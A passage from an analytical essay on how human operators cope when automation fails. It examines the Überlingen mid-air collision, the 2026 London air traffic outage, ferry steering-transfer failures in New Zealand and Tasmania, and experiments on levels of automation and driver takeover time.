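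The third safeguard is to keep all other trains out of the section around a manually driven train until the system can detect it again. This protects passengers even if the hostler gets lost, as long as the blocked section covers everywhere he could have reached, in both directions. The block also delays other trains, so controllers are under pressure to lift it early.

By September 2021 the railway had adopted parts of this. Bernama's *Improvement of LRT operations* (2021) lists the second hostler, the torches and the checklists, along with three measures that Rapid Rail added: a 20 km/h limit on manual driving, an extended manual route reservation, and a buffer zone so that approaching trains stop further away from one that has lost communication.

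The speed limit shortens the stopping distance, which is v²/2a for a train that brakes at a steady rate a. At 1 metre per second squared, a train stops in about 15 metres from 20 km/h and 62 metres from 40 km/h, not counting the driver's reaction time. The limit also makes uncertainty about the train's position grow more slowly. But it does not slow an automatic train coming the other way, so it cannot replace the blocked section.

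The value of a second hostler is harder to judge. Someone whose only job is to check the procedure may well notice that nobody has reported a section number. An unnamed transport expert was therefore too sweeping in telling Free Malaysia Today that most of the proposals added people to an automatic system when people were the problem. But two hostlers in the same dark tunnel have to read the same markers, and if the markers are illegible, neither can correct the other.

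A year after the collision, Prasarana still planned to make its platform markers more visible and replace its radios with a digital system, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Probe on train collision completed, AGC to decide next step, says Wee* (2022). The recommendation to track timed-out trains electronically would do more, since the control centre could see a manually driven train without relying on the hostler's reports. It was one of the seven long-term measures, which Prasarana was still working on with the regulator in September 2021 because some needed more money and outside expertise.

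## Air traffic control at Überlingen in 2002 and London in 2026

Air traffic controllers decide where aircraft go, and computers do much of the supporting work, such as labelling each aircraft on the radar screen, warning of converging paths and notifying the next control centre of incoming flights. When these functions stop, controllers take over that work in addition to their own.

Air traffic controllers lost information when automated systems went down in Zurich on 1 July 2002 and in London on 8 September 2026. The Zurich shutdown was planned, and during it two aircraft collided above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. A software fault caused the London outage, which led to about 2,000 cancelled flights but no collision.

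### What the work at Zurich switched off

Germany had delegated the airspace around Überlingen to the Swiss, but the collision happened over German territory, so the German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, led the inquiry. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes a control centre that was changing how it divided its upper airspace among controllers. Technicians entered the control room at about 21:10 UTC (23:10 local time) for a job that would take about six hours. By 21:18 UTC they had disconnected the controllers' screens from the main radar computer, and the screens were showing a simpler picture from a fallback computer.

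| Function | Normal operation | That night |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft labels | The computer matches each radar target with its flight plan | The controller has to match new targets by hand |
| Visual conflict warning | Appears two minutes before two aircraft come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other at similar heights | Off |
| Audible conflict warning | Sounds once they are within 6.5 nautical miles | Working |
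| Main telephone system | Direct lines to neighbouring centres | Off from 21:23 |
| Backup telephone | Calls out through the public network | Develops a fault |

Two written instructions described the new airspace sectors and the procedures to follow after the work, but did not list what each desk would lose during it. A memorandum of 25 June stated that controllers would be working in fallback mode, but did not explain that they would lose the visual warning and did not mention the telephones. Both controllers on the night shift said they knew nothing of the written instructions. The chief controller had told them about the work when they came on duty, and the system manager briefed them again before it started, but he left out the effects of disconnecting the radar computer. The controller agreed to the telephone switch-off when it happened.

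For the controller, losing the visual warning was therefore much like a silent failure, although technicians had caused it deliberately and on schedule. Like FirstEnergy's operators, he could take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

The audible warning was a poor substitute for the visual one, which should have appeared two minutes earlier, at about 21:33. The BFU says the audible warning came 32 seconds before the collision, which fits the aircraft's speeds. They were flying at right angles to each other at roughly 465 knots each, giving a closing speed of √2 × 465, or about 660 knots, which is 11 nautical miles a minute. At this rate, aircraft 6.5 nautical miles apart meet in about 35 seconds.

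To compensate for fallback mode, Zurich required controllers to keep aircraft at least 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5. At that closing speed, the extra 2 miles added 11 seconds.

### One controller at two desks

The night shift had two controllers. One went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15, a few minutes after the technicians arrived. Management had tolerated this practice for years because there was little traffic at night. The other controller had to plan the traffic, direct it by radar and act as supervisor, with an assistant who was not qualified to control aircraft.

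Two people in the room could have told the controller more about what was missing. Management had assigned a coordinator to liaise between controllers and technicians, and the system manager had stayed past the usual end of his shift. But nobody had explained their tasks to the controller, who assumed that the system manager's work was now his.

Then a delayed Airbus A320 appeared, bound for Friedrichshafen. Neither controller had known about it when the second one left. The remaining controller had to guide it from a neighbouring desk with a separate radio frequency, rolling his chair between the two desks. He also had to telephone Friedrichshafen about the arrival. The main lines were off and the backup was faulty, and he tried the backup seven times without getting through.

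### Eleven calls from Karlsruhe

The German centre at Karlsruhe, which was due to receive one of the two aircraft, could see both on its own radar. Its conflict warning went off at 21:33:24, two minutes and eight seconds before the collision. From 21:33:36 its controllers called Zurich eleven times on the direct line, even using the priority button, but heard only a busy signal and later a ringing tone.

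Zurich had not told neighbouring centres about the work, so the Karlsruhe controllers had no reason to expect the direct line to be dead. Calls to Zurich's direct lines did not transfer to its backup telephone. The agreement between the two centres listed a public telephone number, but the controllers in Karlsruhe had no time to try it.

They could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency. The rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, but they could not reach him. BFU could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

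The main telephone system was working again by 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller. The system recorded three calls from Karlsruhe and one from Friedrichshafen between 21:34:44 and the collision. He answered none of them, and for part of that time he was speaking to one of the aircraft by radio.

### How the two aircraft collided

A Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona reported to Zurich air traffic control at the same height. Paper strips showing each aircraft's route and height had been available since shortly after 21:11, but they did not mark where the routes crossed.

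The controller noticed the conflict more than four minutes after the Tupolev's call. At 21:34:49 he told its crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. At the closing speed calculated above, the aircraft were then about 8 nautical miles apart and came within the 7-mile limit before he finished speaking.

Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision warning system that works independently of the ground. It reads signals from nearby aircraft and, when two are about to collide, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. At 21:34:56 the Boeing's crew received an instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew, who had just started to descend, received one to climb. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the instruction to climb, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

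The controller did not know about these commands, because no automatic link sent them to the ground. The audible warning sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room remembered hearing it, though later checks found no malfunction. At 21:35:03 the controller repeated his instruction to descend and said the other aircraft was ahead to the right, although it was on the Tupolev's left. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent at 21:35:19, but he did not hear them. At 21:35:32 the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. Sixty-nine people died on the Tupolev and two on the Boeing.

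BFU lists two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending despite the TCAS command to climb. As underlying causes, it lists the contradictory international rules about TCAS and the staffing of the night shift. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU does not list the maintenance work as a cause.

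Staffing arguably mattered more than the missing equipment. The controller still had a radar picture and the strips, and a colleague at the second desk could have spotted two aircraft at the same height on crossing routes. But the maintenance removed the protections that mattered most to someone working alone. A visual warning at 21:33, or a telephone call from Karlsruhe soon after, would have given him nearly two more minutes. Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich centre, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

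### London loses its flight data

London Area Control directs aircraft above about 24,500 feet over England and Wales, around 6,500 flights on a typical September day. Its flight data comes from a central computer system called the National Airspace System, which stores flight plans, gives each aircraft an identification code and matches each plan to the right radar track. NATS, the air traffic company that runs both, explains the failure in a preliminary report to the government and promised a full report within 60 days (NATS, 2026).

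On the morning of 8 September, the central system was processing a manual request for an aircraft's code when it paused to handle a more urgent one. An old software defect kept it from resuming the first request correctly, and the corrupted result spread to some later flight data. Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026) quotes NATS as saying that the update would have completed normally if the urgent request had arrived "one millisecond earlier or later".

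The link between the central system and London is designed to disconnect after a serious data error, to contain the damage. Engineers learned at 10:02 that the link had disconnected. At 10:06 they reported that the system seemed to have recovered, with no effect on operations, but they kept investigating. The link disconnected again at 12:32, and NATS declared a major incident. NATS was restricting flights by 12:45, and the system failed completely at 13:32.

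These times come from Formosa Deportiva's *Flight chaos for hundreds of thousands was caused in millisecond*, which relays NATS's timeline. Antena 3's *Haos pe aeroporturile din Marea Britanie după o eroare de software* gives the same times and credits The Guardian, so the two may share a source, but they disagree on whether the restart began at 14:50 or 13:50. NATS says in its own summary that its chief executive alerted government officials at 13:25 and that the first call with airlines and airports was at 13:40.

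As with FirstEnergy's restarted server, the apparent recovery at 10:06 was little evidence that the data was sound. Traffic ran as usual for almost two and a half hours between the two disconnections. It is unclear from accounts of the London failure whether the second disconnection came from data corrupted at 10:00 or from a new error. If the timing really had to be right to the millisecond, the same coincidence seems unlikely to have happened twice in one morning, so the original corruption is the better guess.

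### What the London controllers kept

The controllers lost access to some live flight data, but they could see aircraft on radar and speak to the pilots throughout the failure. Unlike the hostler in Kuala Lumpur, the pilots did not need to report their positions by voice.

Handovers were the main task controllers had to do by hand. When an aircraft leaves one unit's airspace, the next unit needs to know which flight it is, where it will cross the boundary and at what height. Computers normally pass this on. Without them, controllers had to arrange each handover with neighbouring units in the UK and abroad. The height agreed for a crossing is a commitment to another controller, and a radar screen does not show it.

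This took more work per aircraft, so NATS let fewer aircraft in. It limited or stopped departures from British and foreign airports. Arrivals then outnumbered departures, airports ran short of space on the ground, and some aircraft already in the air had to divert.

NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, about 24% fewer than the forecast of around 8,000. That figure covers the whole day, but the restrictions lasted less than seven hours. If the forecast flights had been spread evenly between 6 a.m. and midnight, about 3,000 would have fallen within the restricted period. Losing 1,900 of those would be a cut of nearly two-thirds, although some of the losses probably came later, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

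The fault affected only London Area Control. But NATS restricted flights across the UK because it had to restart the central system, according to Eastern Eye's *How did a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?*. Gulf News' *A millisecond software glitch led to more than 2,000 cancelled UK flights* reports that the restrictions stayed in place while staff restarted the systems and reloaded the flight data. Full operations resumed at 19:30, but clearing the passenger backlog took more than two days.

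### Whose account of safety?

NATS says that its procedures and training kept all aircraft safe. Its chief executive, Martin Rolfe, said that safety was never in question. So far, this is the company's assessment of its own performance. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, said she was pleased that passengers' safety had been protected, but she was responding to the same report.

Alexander asked the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, to check the findings independently. The CAA plans an initial report by the end of January 2027 and a final one by 8 March, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026). NATS's full report was due by mid-November 2026, but it is unclear whether NATS has published it. NATS has published a report on a fault at its Prestwick centre, but that report concerns a separate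 disruption on 21 September, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*.

Collisions are extremely rare even when controllers make mistakes, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the afternoon was safe. Radar recordings would be better evidence because they would show whether any aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, particularly in the minutes before the restrictions took effect.

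The CAA will also examine how resilient NATS's systems are. Rolfe said the failure was unrelated to the one in August 2023, when a flight plan contained two different waypoints with the same name. That plan forced the main system into a fail-safe mode, and the backup did the same because it shared the fault, as on the Cambrian line.

### The American ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the country for more than four hours. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said that overloaded switches and routers began supplying inconsistent data at about 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time. Controllers shut down the affected systems as a precaution, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026), and the FAA ordered the stop about 18 minutes after the trouble began.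 It let flights resume at 8:15 p.m.

Shutting the systems down cost the controllers information, but it also kept them from relying on false data, as the Cambrian line's signallers had.

The FAA does not appear to have said which radar feeds and radio links still worked. Duffy said the problem affected all 22 regional centres that direct aircraft between airports. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said two areas of the country could still communicate "just fine" (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*). The FAA, again reporting on its own operations, said it had accounted for every flight, and aircraft already in the air continued to their destinations. This suggests that controllers could still locate aircraft and reach pilots by some means, but it does not establish that every centre kept its normal radar and radio.

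### Why fewer aircraft help

A controller's workload is roughly the number of aircraft multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 aircraft an hour pass through a sector and each needs one minute of attention. The controller then has 20 minutes an hour left to scan the screen and notice problems. If a manual handover adds 45 seconds per aircraft, the same traffic needs 70 minutes of work an hour, and the controller falls ten minutes further behind every hour.

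The sector can accept only 23 aircraft an hour if the controller's workload is to return to 40 minutes. If the controller also needs ten minutes an hour to check or re-enter flight data, the number falls to 17. Reducing traffic therefore prevents overload and also gives people time to find the information the computer no longer provides, while less new information is lost. Pilots and plant operators usually cannot gain time this way, because the aircraft still has to fly and the reactor still produces heat.

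The Zurich controller was in charge of very few aircraft, so light traffic alone does not keep a controller's workload manageable. He had to do two jobs at separate desks at the same time, and the unanswered telephone calls took up attention that light traffic should have freed. Zurich's managers could have reduced his load by keeping the second controller in the room during the maintenance. They could also have told Karlsruhe and Munich about the work and agreed with them on another way to call. The shutdown was planned, so they had at least six days to arrange this.

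Zurich and London differ too much for the comparison to prove that cutting traffic prevented a collision in 2026. London's controllers had practised their fallback procedures, and they knew that flight data was missing. But the arithmetic does not depend on the comparison, and controllers probably could not have coordinated a full afternoon's flights by hand for long.

Cutting traffic also works slowly. An order to stop departures does not affect aircraft already flying, and more than 3,000 flights were flying to US airports when the FAA gave its order, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). Controllers have to handle these flights with whatever information they have left, and the load falls only as the aircraft land. Holding aircraft on the ground early therefore helps more than holding them later, but early on nobody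 may know whether the fault is serious. At 10:06 in London, when the link was apparently working again, a restriction would have looked like an expensive overreaction.

The trade body Airlines UK counted more than 330,000 affected passengers, and Ryanair demanded Rolfe's resignation. If regulators and airlines judge NATS only by the number of cancelled flights, its managers will have a reason to wait longer before restricting traffic next time.

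## Two ships whose crews could not take over from the autopilot

On the evening of 21 June 2024, the officers of the New Zealand ferry Aratere could see that the autopilot was steering their ship toward the shore. The rudders worked and a crew member stood ready at the wheel, but the button that should have transferred control to the wheel did nothing. Thirteen months later, a small cargo ship off Tasmania went without normal steering for more than eight hours, even though it had a working backup control on the bridge.

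In most of the earlier cases, the fallback controllers did not know the condition of the process or what had failed. These two crews knew where their ships were going but did not know how to take control from the autopilot.

### The Aratere's 34-degree turn

New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) reconstructs the accident in *Passenger and freight ferry Aratere Grounding Titoki Bay, Picton* (2026). The ferry had left Picton for Wellington with 48 people on board. The night master was in command and supervising a relieving master, an experienced captain who was directing the ferry's course while getting to know the ship again.

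The autopilot stored the route as a series of waypoints, places where the course changes. In the mode the two masters had chosen, it held a steady course until someone pressed the "execute" button, then made the next planned turn. Whenever the ship passed a waypoint, the autopilot loaded the turn for the following one.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:25:54 | The ship passes the Mabel Island waypoint |
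| 21:26:01 | The crew engage the autopilot |
| 21:26:30 | The relieving master presses "execute" |
| About 21:27:02 | The night master notices the turn and orders manual steering |
| 21:27:43 | The night master puts the engines full astern |
| 21:28:06 | The crew engage the override levers |
| 21:28:50 | The ship is aground |

The relieving master expected a 3-degree turn to the right at Mabel Island. But the ship had passed that waypoint seven seconds before the crew engaged the autopilot, so "execute" started the next turn, of 34 degrees.

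This autopilot did what the crew had set it to do. TAIC found no evidence that a mechanical failure contributed, and considers it virtually certain that the turn resulted from how the crew operated the autopilot. The setting did not match what the relieving master expected, and the missing information was part of the controller's state, namely which turn it had loaded.

A colleague might have noticed it, but the night master was both supervising and acting as co-pilot, and the officer who normally checked the navigation was busy with other tasks. The two masters discussed the autopilot's modes only when they were about to use it. TAIC considers that, with a thorough briefing before departure, the crew would very likely have avoided the turn or detected it sooner.

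### The two-degree rule

The night master ordered the wheel hard to the left. The helmsman pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel, but the autopilot kept control of the rudders. Another officer ran over and pressed the button again, and the night master tried from a different console, but neither attempt worked.

The Aratere had five consoles that could control the rudders. A new steering control system, installed the month before, passed control from one console to another only if their rudder settings matched within 2 degrees:

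|r_new − r_current| ≤ 2°

The autopilot had begun the turn with 9 degrees of right rudder. With the wheel centred, its setting differed from the autopilot's by 9 degrees, and turning it left increased the difference. To satisfy the rule, the person at the wheel would have had to turn it between 7 and 11 degrees to the right, towards the shore, and press the button before steering left.

The rule is sensible because it prevents unexpected turns. If control passes to a wheel set to a different angle, the rudders swing to that angle at once. Bumpless transfer prevents this automatically, whereas the Aratere's crew had to match the settings themselves. In this emergency, however, they wanted a sudden swing to the left.

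The crew could have bypassed the rule by holding down the button on the central steering console for five seconds, which forced the autopilot to give up control whatever the settings. They had no training in either the rule or the forced takeover. Duncan Roy, the head of Interislander, the KiwiRail business that ran the ferry, said nobody in the organisation had known that the five-second override was needed, according to NZ Herald's *Aratere grounding final report may be 18 months away*. The system also gave no clear sign that mismatched settings were blocking the transfer, so the button could have seemed broken to the crew.

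The crew had another way to steer. In follow-up steering, a person sets a rudder angle, and the equipment moves the rudder until a sensor shows that angle. In non-follow-up steering, the rudder moves while the person holds a lever or switch, and stops when the person releases it or the rudder reaches its limit.

The Aratere's wheel was a follow-up control, but the centre console also had two small non-follow-up levers that overrode all other steering commands. The rudders moved left when the crew engaged these levers, 64 seconds after the night master noticed the turn. At 13 knots, the ship had travelled about 430 metres in that time. TAIC does not explain why nobody used the levers sooner. The officers may have expected the button to work on the next try, as it always had.

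TAIC considers it very likely that a crew trained in the matching rule and the forced takeover would have corrected the turn before the ship ran aground. The timing supports this, because a five-second press straight after the order would have given the crew control of the rudders about a minute earlier than the levers did.

### Why nobody knew the rule

The ferry had made 83 crossings with the new system. The crew normally aligned the controls before transferring them, as is good practice, so they had usually met the condition without knowing it existed. Some of them recalled an earlier transfer problem like the one that evening, but crews mostly discover a condition like this when they take over in a hurry.

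The old system had transferred control whether or not the settings matched. Interislander regarded the new one, made by Kongsberg, as a like-for-like replacement, which the company's procedure for managing changes exempted. The first project manager had noted that Kongsberg should train the bridge crew, but nobody acted on the note, and the contract did not include training. Instead, a Kongsberg technician gave one master a "5-minute handover" during sea trials, and that master told colleagues about it when possible.

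Some of the crew tried to learn the system from its manual, but it was generic and did not describe the procedures for their ship. A contractor had recommended a ship-specific manual, and nobody acted on that either. TAIC puts much of the blame on the lack of a project manager responsible for the whole change until the ship was safely back in service. This seems right, since Interislander could not have trained its crew to use a function it did not know about.

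### A loose linkage on the Matthew Flinders III

The Matthew Flinders III was crossing Bass Strait to Flinders Island on 23 July 2025 with fertiliser, farm machinery and a crew of five. At about 23:45 an autopilot alarm sounded and the ship began turning left. The master, who was alone on the bridge, saw from an indicator that the rudders were hard to the left, took the engines out of gear and called the engineer. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the incident in *Steering failure involving Matthew Flinders III* (2026).

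Here, equipment had failed. A sensor measured the rudder angle for the autopilot through a linkage arm, and the screws securing it had come loose, so the reading froze. If the autopilot had commanded 3 degrees of left rudder while the reading was stuck at 1 degree, the calculated error would have stayed at 2 degrees however far the rudders moved, and the autopilot would have kept driving them left until they reached their limit.

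Manual follow-up steering relied on the same sensor, so one fault disabled both.

| Way of steering | Needs the failed sensor? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Yes | Drove the rudders hard left |
| Follow-up controls on the bridge | Yes | Unavailable |
| Non-follow-up toggle switches on the bridge | No | Available, but the master did not use them |
| Different power on the two propellers | No | Gave limited control once the crew had centred the rudders |

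The names of the two manual modes are easy to confuse. In one of its formal findings, the ATSB identifies non-follow-up steering as the mode that failed, although its own analysis shows that follow-up steering failed.

### Two meanings of "emergency steering"

The master asked the engineer to engage emergency steering. On this ship, the term could mean either the set of toggle switches or an electric pump that supplied hydraulic pressure if the main pump failed. The master, the operations manager and the company's director all took it to mean the pump. The engineer started the pump, but it made no difference because the hydraulics were not the problem.

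The crew could activate the toggles only from a panel in the engine room, so one person had to activate them and another had to steer with them from the bridge. The engineer told investigators that he or she had switched to the toggles and informed the bridge, but the master did not remember the message and did not know that he or she had to steer with them. Even a message that got through might not have helped, because the three toggles had no labels. The master knew of the two at the sides of the bridge but not what they did, and was unfamiliar with the one on the centre console.

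At about 00:15 the master asked the crew to disconnect the steering gear so that they could centre the rudders by hand. They finished at 00:56, using a chain hoist, and then steered by varying the power on the two propellers. In the swell, this was not enough to hold a steady course. The ATSB says the toggles were available throughout, but after 00:56 the crew would have had to reconnect the steering gear before the toggles could move the rudders. The best opportunity to use them was therefore in the first 70 minutes.

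The master also had a possible clue to the fault. The autopilot's control unit displayed the rudder angle from one sensor, and the indicators at the sides of the bridge displayed it from another. While the rudders were hard over, the two readings probably disagreed, which would have pointed to the autopilot's sensor. At about 08:15, while the engineer was checking that sensor, the master noticed the autopilot's reading change and told the engineer, who then found the loose arm. After the crew tightened the screws and reconnected the gear, the steering worked normally.

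### Would training or better controls have helped more?

Training on the Matthew Flinders III was inadequate. The rules required an emergency steering drill every three months, but the last one on record was in October 2024, before the master joined the company. During that drill the ship was moored, and the previous master walked the crew around and explained the equipment. There is no record that anyone activated the toggles. The new master had about 40 years at sea, and a few minutes of steering with the toggles would probably have been enough to learn them.

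But the ship's design also made it depend heavily on training. International rules require larger ships to have a way of changing steering modes from the helm. At 298 gross tons, the Matthew Flinders III was just below the 300-ton threshold. It still had to display simple changeover instructions on the bridge, but none were posted. The written procedure for a loss of steering required the master to have the engineer engage "emergency steering" but did not specify which kind. Labels and posted instructions would have been especially useful because most of the company's crew were casual workers, and the instructions would have remained on board after trained workers left.

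Instructions would have been less useful to the Aratere's crew, who had no time to read them. The ship stopped aground less than two minutes after the night master noticed the turn, whereas the Matthew Flinders III's crew had hours, and help by telephone from the operations manager. Training could have prepared the Aratere's crew to hold the button down for five seconds, which is easy to remember, but it is harder to rely on people to steer towards the shore first to match the settings. A console message telling the crew to keep holding the button would have helped more than instructions or training, if it had appeared at the first failed attempt.

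A later incident on the Aratere also suggests that training was not enough. Roy said in 2024 that everyone on its bridge now knew how to use the system and had been tested on it. On 3 July 2025 the crew tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering near the entrance to Tory Channel, and only one of the two rudders transferred. They abandoned the approach and regained control without an accident. Kongsberg traced the problem to the two-degree rule, widened the limit to 15 degrees and added a status display to the console. TAIC does not report how the crew had set the controls that day, so they may have made a mistake that training should have prevented.

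If the autopilot still had 9 degrees of right rudder when the Aratere's crew tried to take over in 2024, the wider limit would have let them do so with the wheel centred, but not with the wheel already turned hard left.

A transfer can also succeed but leave the steering in the wrong mode. In January 2022 the master of the cement carrier Goliath was manoeuvring in port at Devonport, Tasmania, from a console at the side of the bridge. He was using a joystick that could slow the ship by setting the rudders to redirect the propeller's thrust. But the steering was in manual mode, so the joystick had no effect, and when he ordered full ahead to slow down, the ship accelerated. He discovered the mistake from the rudder indicator seconds before the ship hit two moored tugs, which later sank, according to The Maritime Executive's *ATSB Releases Initial Report on the Goliath Collision*.

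### Changes by the operators

Bass Strait Freight, which runs the Matthew Flinders III, now assesses every crew member on switching between steering modes and has appointed an experienced master to check its captains. It has also posted a simple changeover procedure on the bridge and in the engine room. The ATSB accepted the changes to training, but issued a formal recommendation because the company had promised to amend its emergency procedures without giving details or a date. The published list of changes does not include labels for the toggles or a mode switch on the bridge.

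Interislander gave the Aratere's crew a manual for their own ship, trained them on the steering system and brought in outside assessors to observe its bridge crews. It also revised its procedure for managing changes. TAIC was satisfied and made no recommendations, although its report does not specify whether the revised procedure covers like-for-like replacements, which the old one exempted. KiwiRail pleaded guilty to health and safety charges, and in May 2026 a court fined it NZ$375,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$25,000 in costs, according to Maritime NZ's *KiwiRail sentenced over 2024 grounding of Aratere* (2026). The ferry had left service in August 2025, less than seven weeks after the incident that led Kongsberg to widen the limit.

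In November 2026, the main steering of a new Australian ferry, Spirit of Tasmania IV, failed while the crew were switching from autopilot to manual control on the way to Geelong, according to UA.News' *TT-Line suspends ferry autopilot near Geelong over steering failures*, citing ABC News. The crew switched to a separate backup system from another manufacturer, and a tug escorted the ferry into port. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is still investigating the cause.

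The ferry's operator, TT-Line, first stopped using the autopilot near Geelong. The authorities then ordered it not to use the autopilot on any part of the Bass Strait crossing, according to Cedar News' *Spirit of Tasmania operator told not to use autopilot for entire voyage* (2026). The order avoids the transfer from autopilot to manual steering, during which the steering failed, but the crew now have to steer by hand for the whole crossing.

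## Driving experiments: how long drivers need to understand the traffic again

The accidents described so far cannot be rerun under different conditions, so nobody can test whether the Aratere would still have turned towards the shore if a helmsman had steered from the start. In an experiment, researchers can give some people more automation than others, make it fail at a chosen moment and compare how well they cope.

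In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task and varied how much of the deciding it did. They measured people's situation awareness and how long they took to decide after the system failed. People who had worked with more automation were less aware of the situation and slower to decide, although they did not rate their workload differently. The middle levels of automation, which left people a part in the decisions, seemed to be the best compromise.

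### Thirty students and a screen of moving boxes

Kaber and Endsley (1997) tested that compromise in finer steps in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. They divided a control task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Assigning each function to the person, the computer or both produced ten levels of automation, four of which appear below.

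| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty university students watched boxes of different sizes and colours move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. The students could never eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy.

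Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed over to the student three times, at random, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only to carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer when both they and the computer proposed strategies, perhaps because considering the computer's suggestions was extra work. But they overlooked the most boxes under manual control, and fewer as automation increased. So even in normal operation, the best level of automation depended on whether it mattered more to deal with many boxes or to overlook few.

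*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by the same two researchers, again examines intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. Its results were less clear than the 1995 study's. The amount of automation had almost no consistent relation to performance after a failure, and situation awareness tended to be better at the higher levels.

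### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped write. It covered 18 experiments and found that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

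The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to compare that order with the order of the results. Tau is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a better result, −1 if every increase goes with a worse one, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
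| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence for automation's benefits is stronger than the evidence for its harms. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five found that it worsened with more automation and three found no clear relation. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The analysis treated every statistically insignificant difference as a tie, so it may have missed real effects in small experiments.

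The damage seemed to depend on which function the computer took over. In the leaking-tank example, a computer that points out an unusual valve position interprets information for the operator, while one that sets the valve also chooses the action. In the six experiments where automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions, tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. Only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a failure, so this figure is weak evidence.

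Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect on professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators worked through test procedures for a pressure relief system, by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. In some runs a valve failed to close, much as at Three Mile Island. Crews with more computer support handled this no worse than the others, and their situation awareness was better on the measure used. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

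Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a plant valve rather than in the computer support. The support kept working, so it is no surprise if it helped operators deal with the fault. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open. The operators themselves reported feeling further out of the loop with more support.

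I think the objection about the valve is right, so the two sides were largely testing different things. The nuclear experiment is still useful, because people often have to find a fault in the process while the automation is running. It suggests that support with procedures does no harm in that situation, at least among trained crews. With only eight crews per condition, it could have missed a moderate effect. Wickens and colleagues were defending their own model, but they accept that its application to real work is still an open question.

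### Three things that "takeover time" can mean

Unlike nuclear crews, drivers have little training and often only seconds to act. A takeover request is a signal from an automated vehicle that the driver must resume control. Driving studies commonly measure how long the takeover takes after this request, but the measured time depends on what the researchers count as its end.

| What the researchers time | How they can measure it | What it can miss |
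|---|---|---|
| Hands back on the wheel | Sensors, or the first movement of the wheel or pedals | The driver may not know why control has changed |
| Stable control | Lane position and small steering corrections | The car may be running smoothly towards a hazard |
| Understanding of the traffic | Questions during a freeze, eye movements, the next decision | Questions interrupt the task, and drivers can look without understanding |

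In simulators, drivers usually have their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds, though some take much longer when nothing is urgent. Steering can take tens of seconds to settle. There is no comparable figure for understanding the traffic, partly because understanding has no single end point. A driver may know about the lorry in front well before noticing the motorcycle behind.

Suppose a driver takes over at 130 km/h and wants to move left to overtake. A car in the left lane is 80 metres behind, travelling at 160 km/h, so it gains 8.3 metres a second. Two seconds later, the driver checks the mirror and sees the car 63 metres back, which looks like plenty of room. After another six seconds, the gap is 13 metres.

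The driver has held the wheel since the start and may be steering perfectly. The driver also got the right position from the mirror check, but could not easily judge the closing speed from one glance. A driver who had been watching the mirrors for the previous minute would probably have known it. In the terms used earlier, this driver knew the condition of the process but not its recent history, and could not anticipate what came next.

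### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

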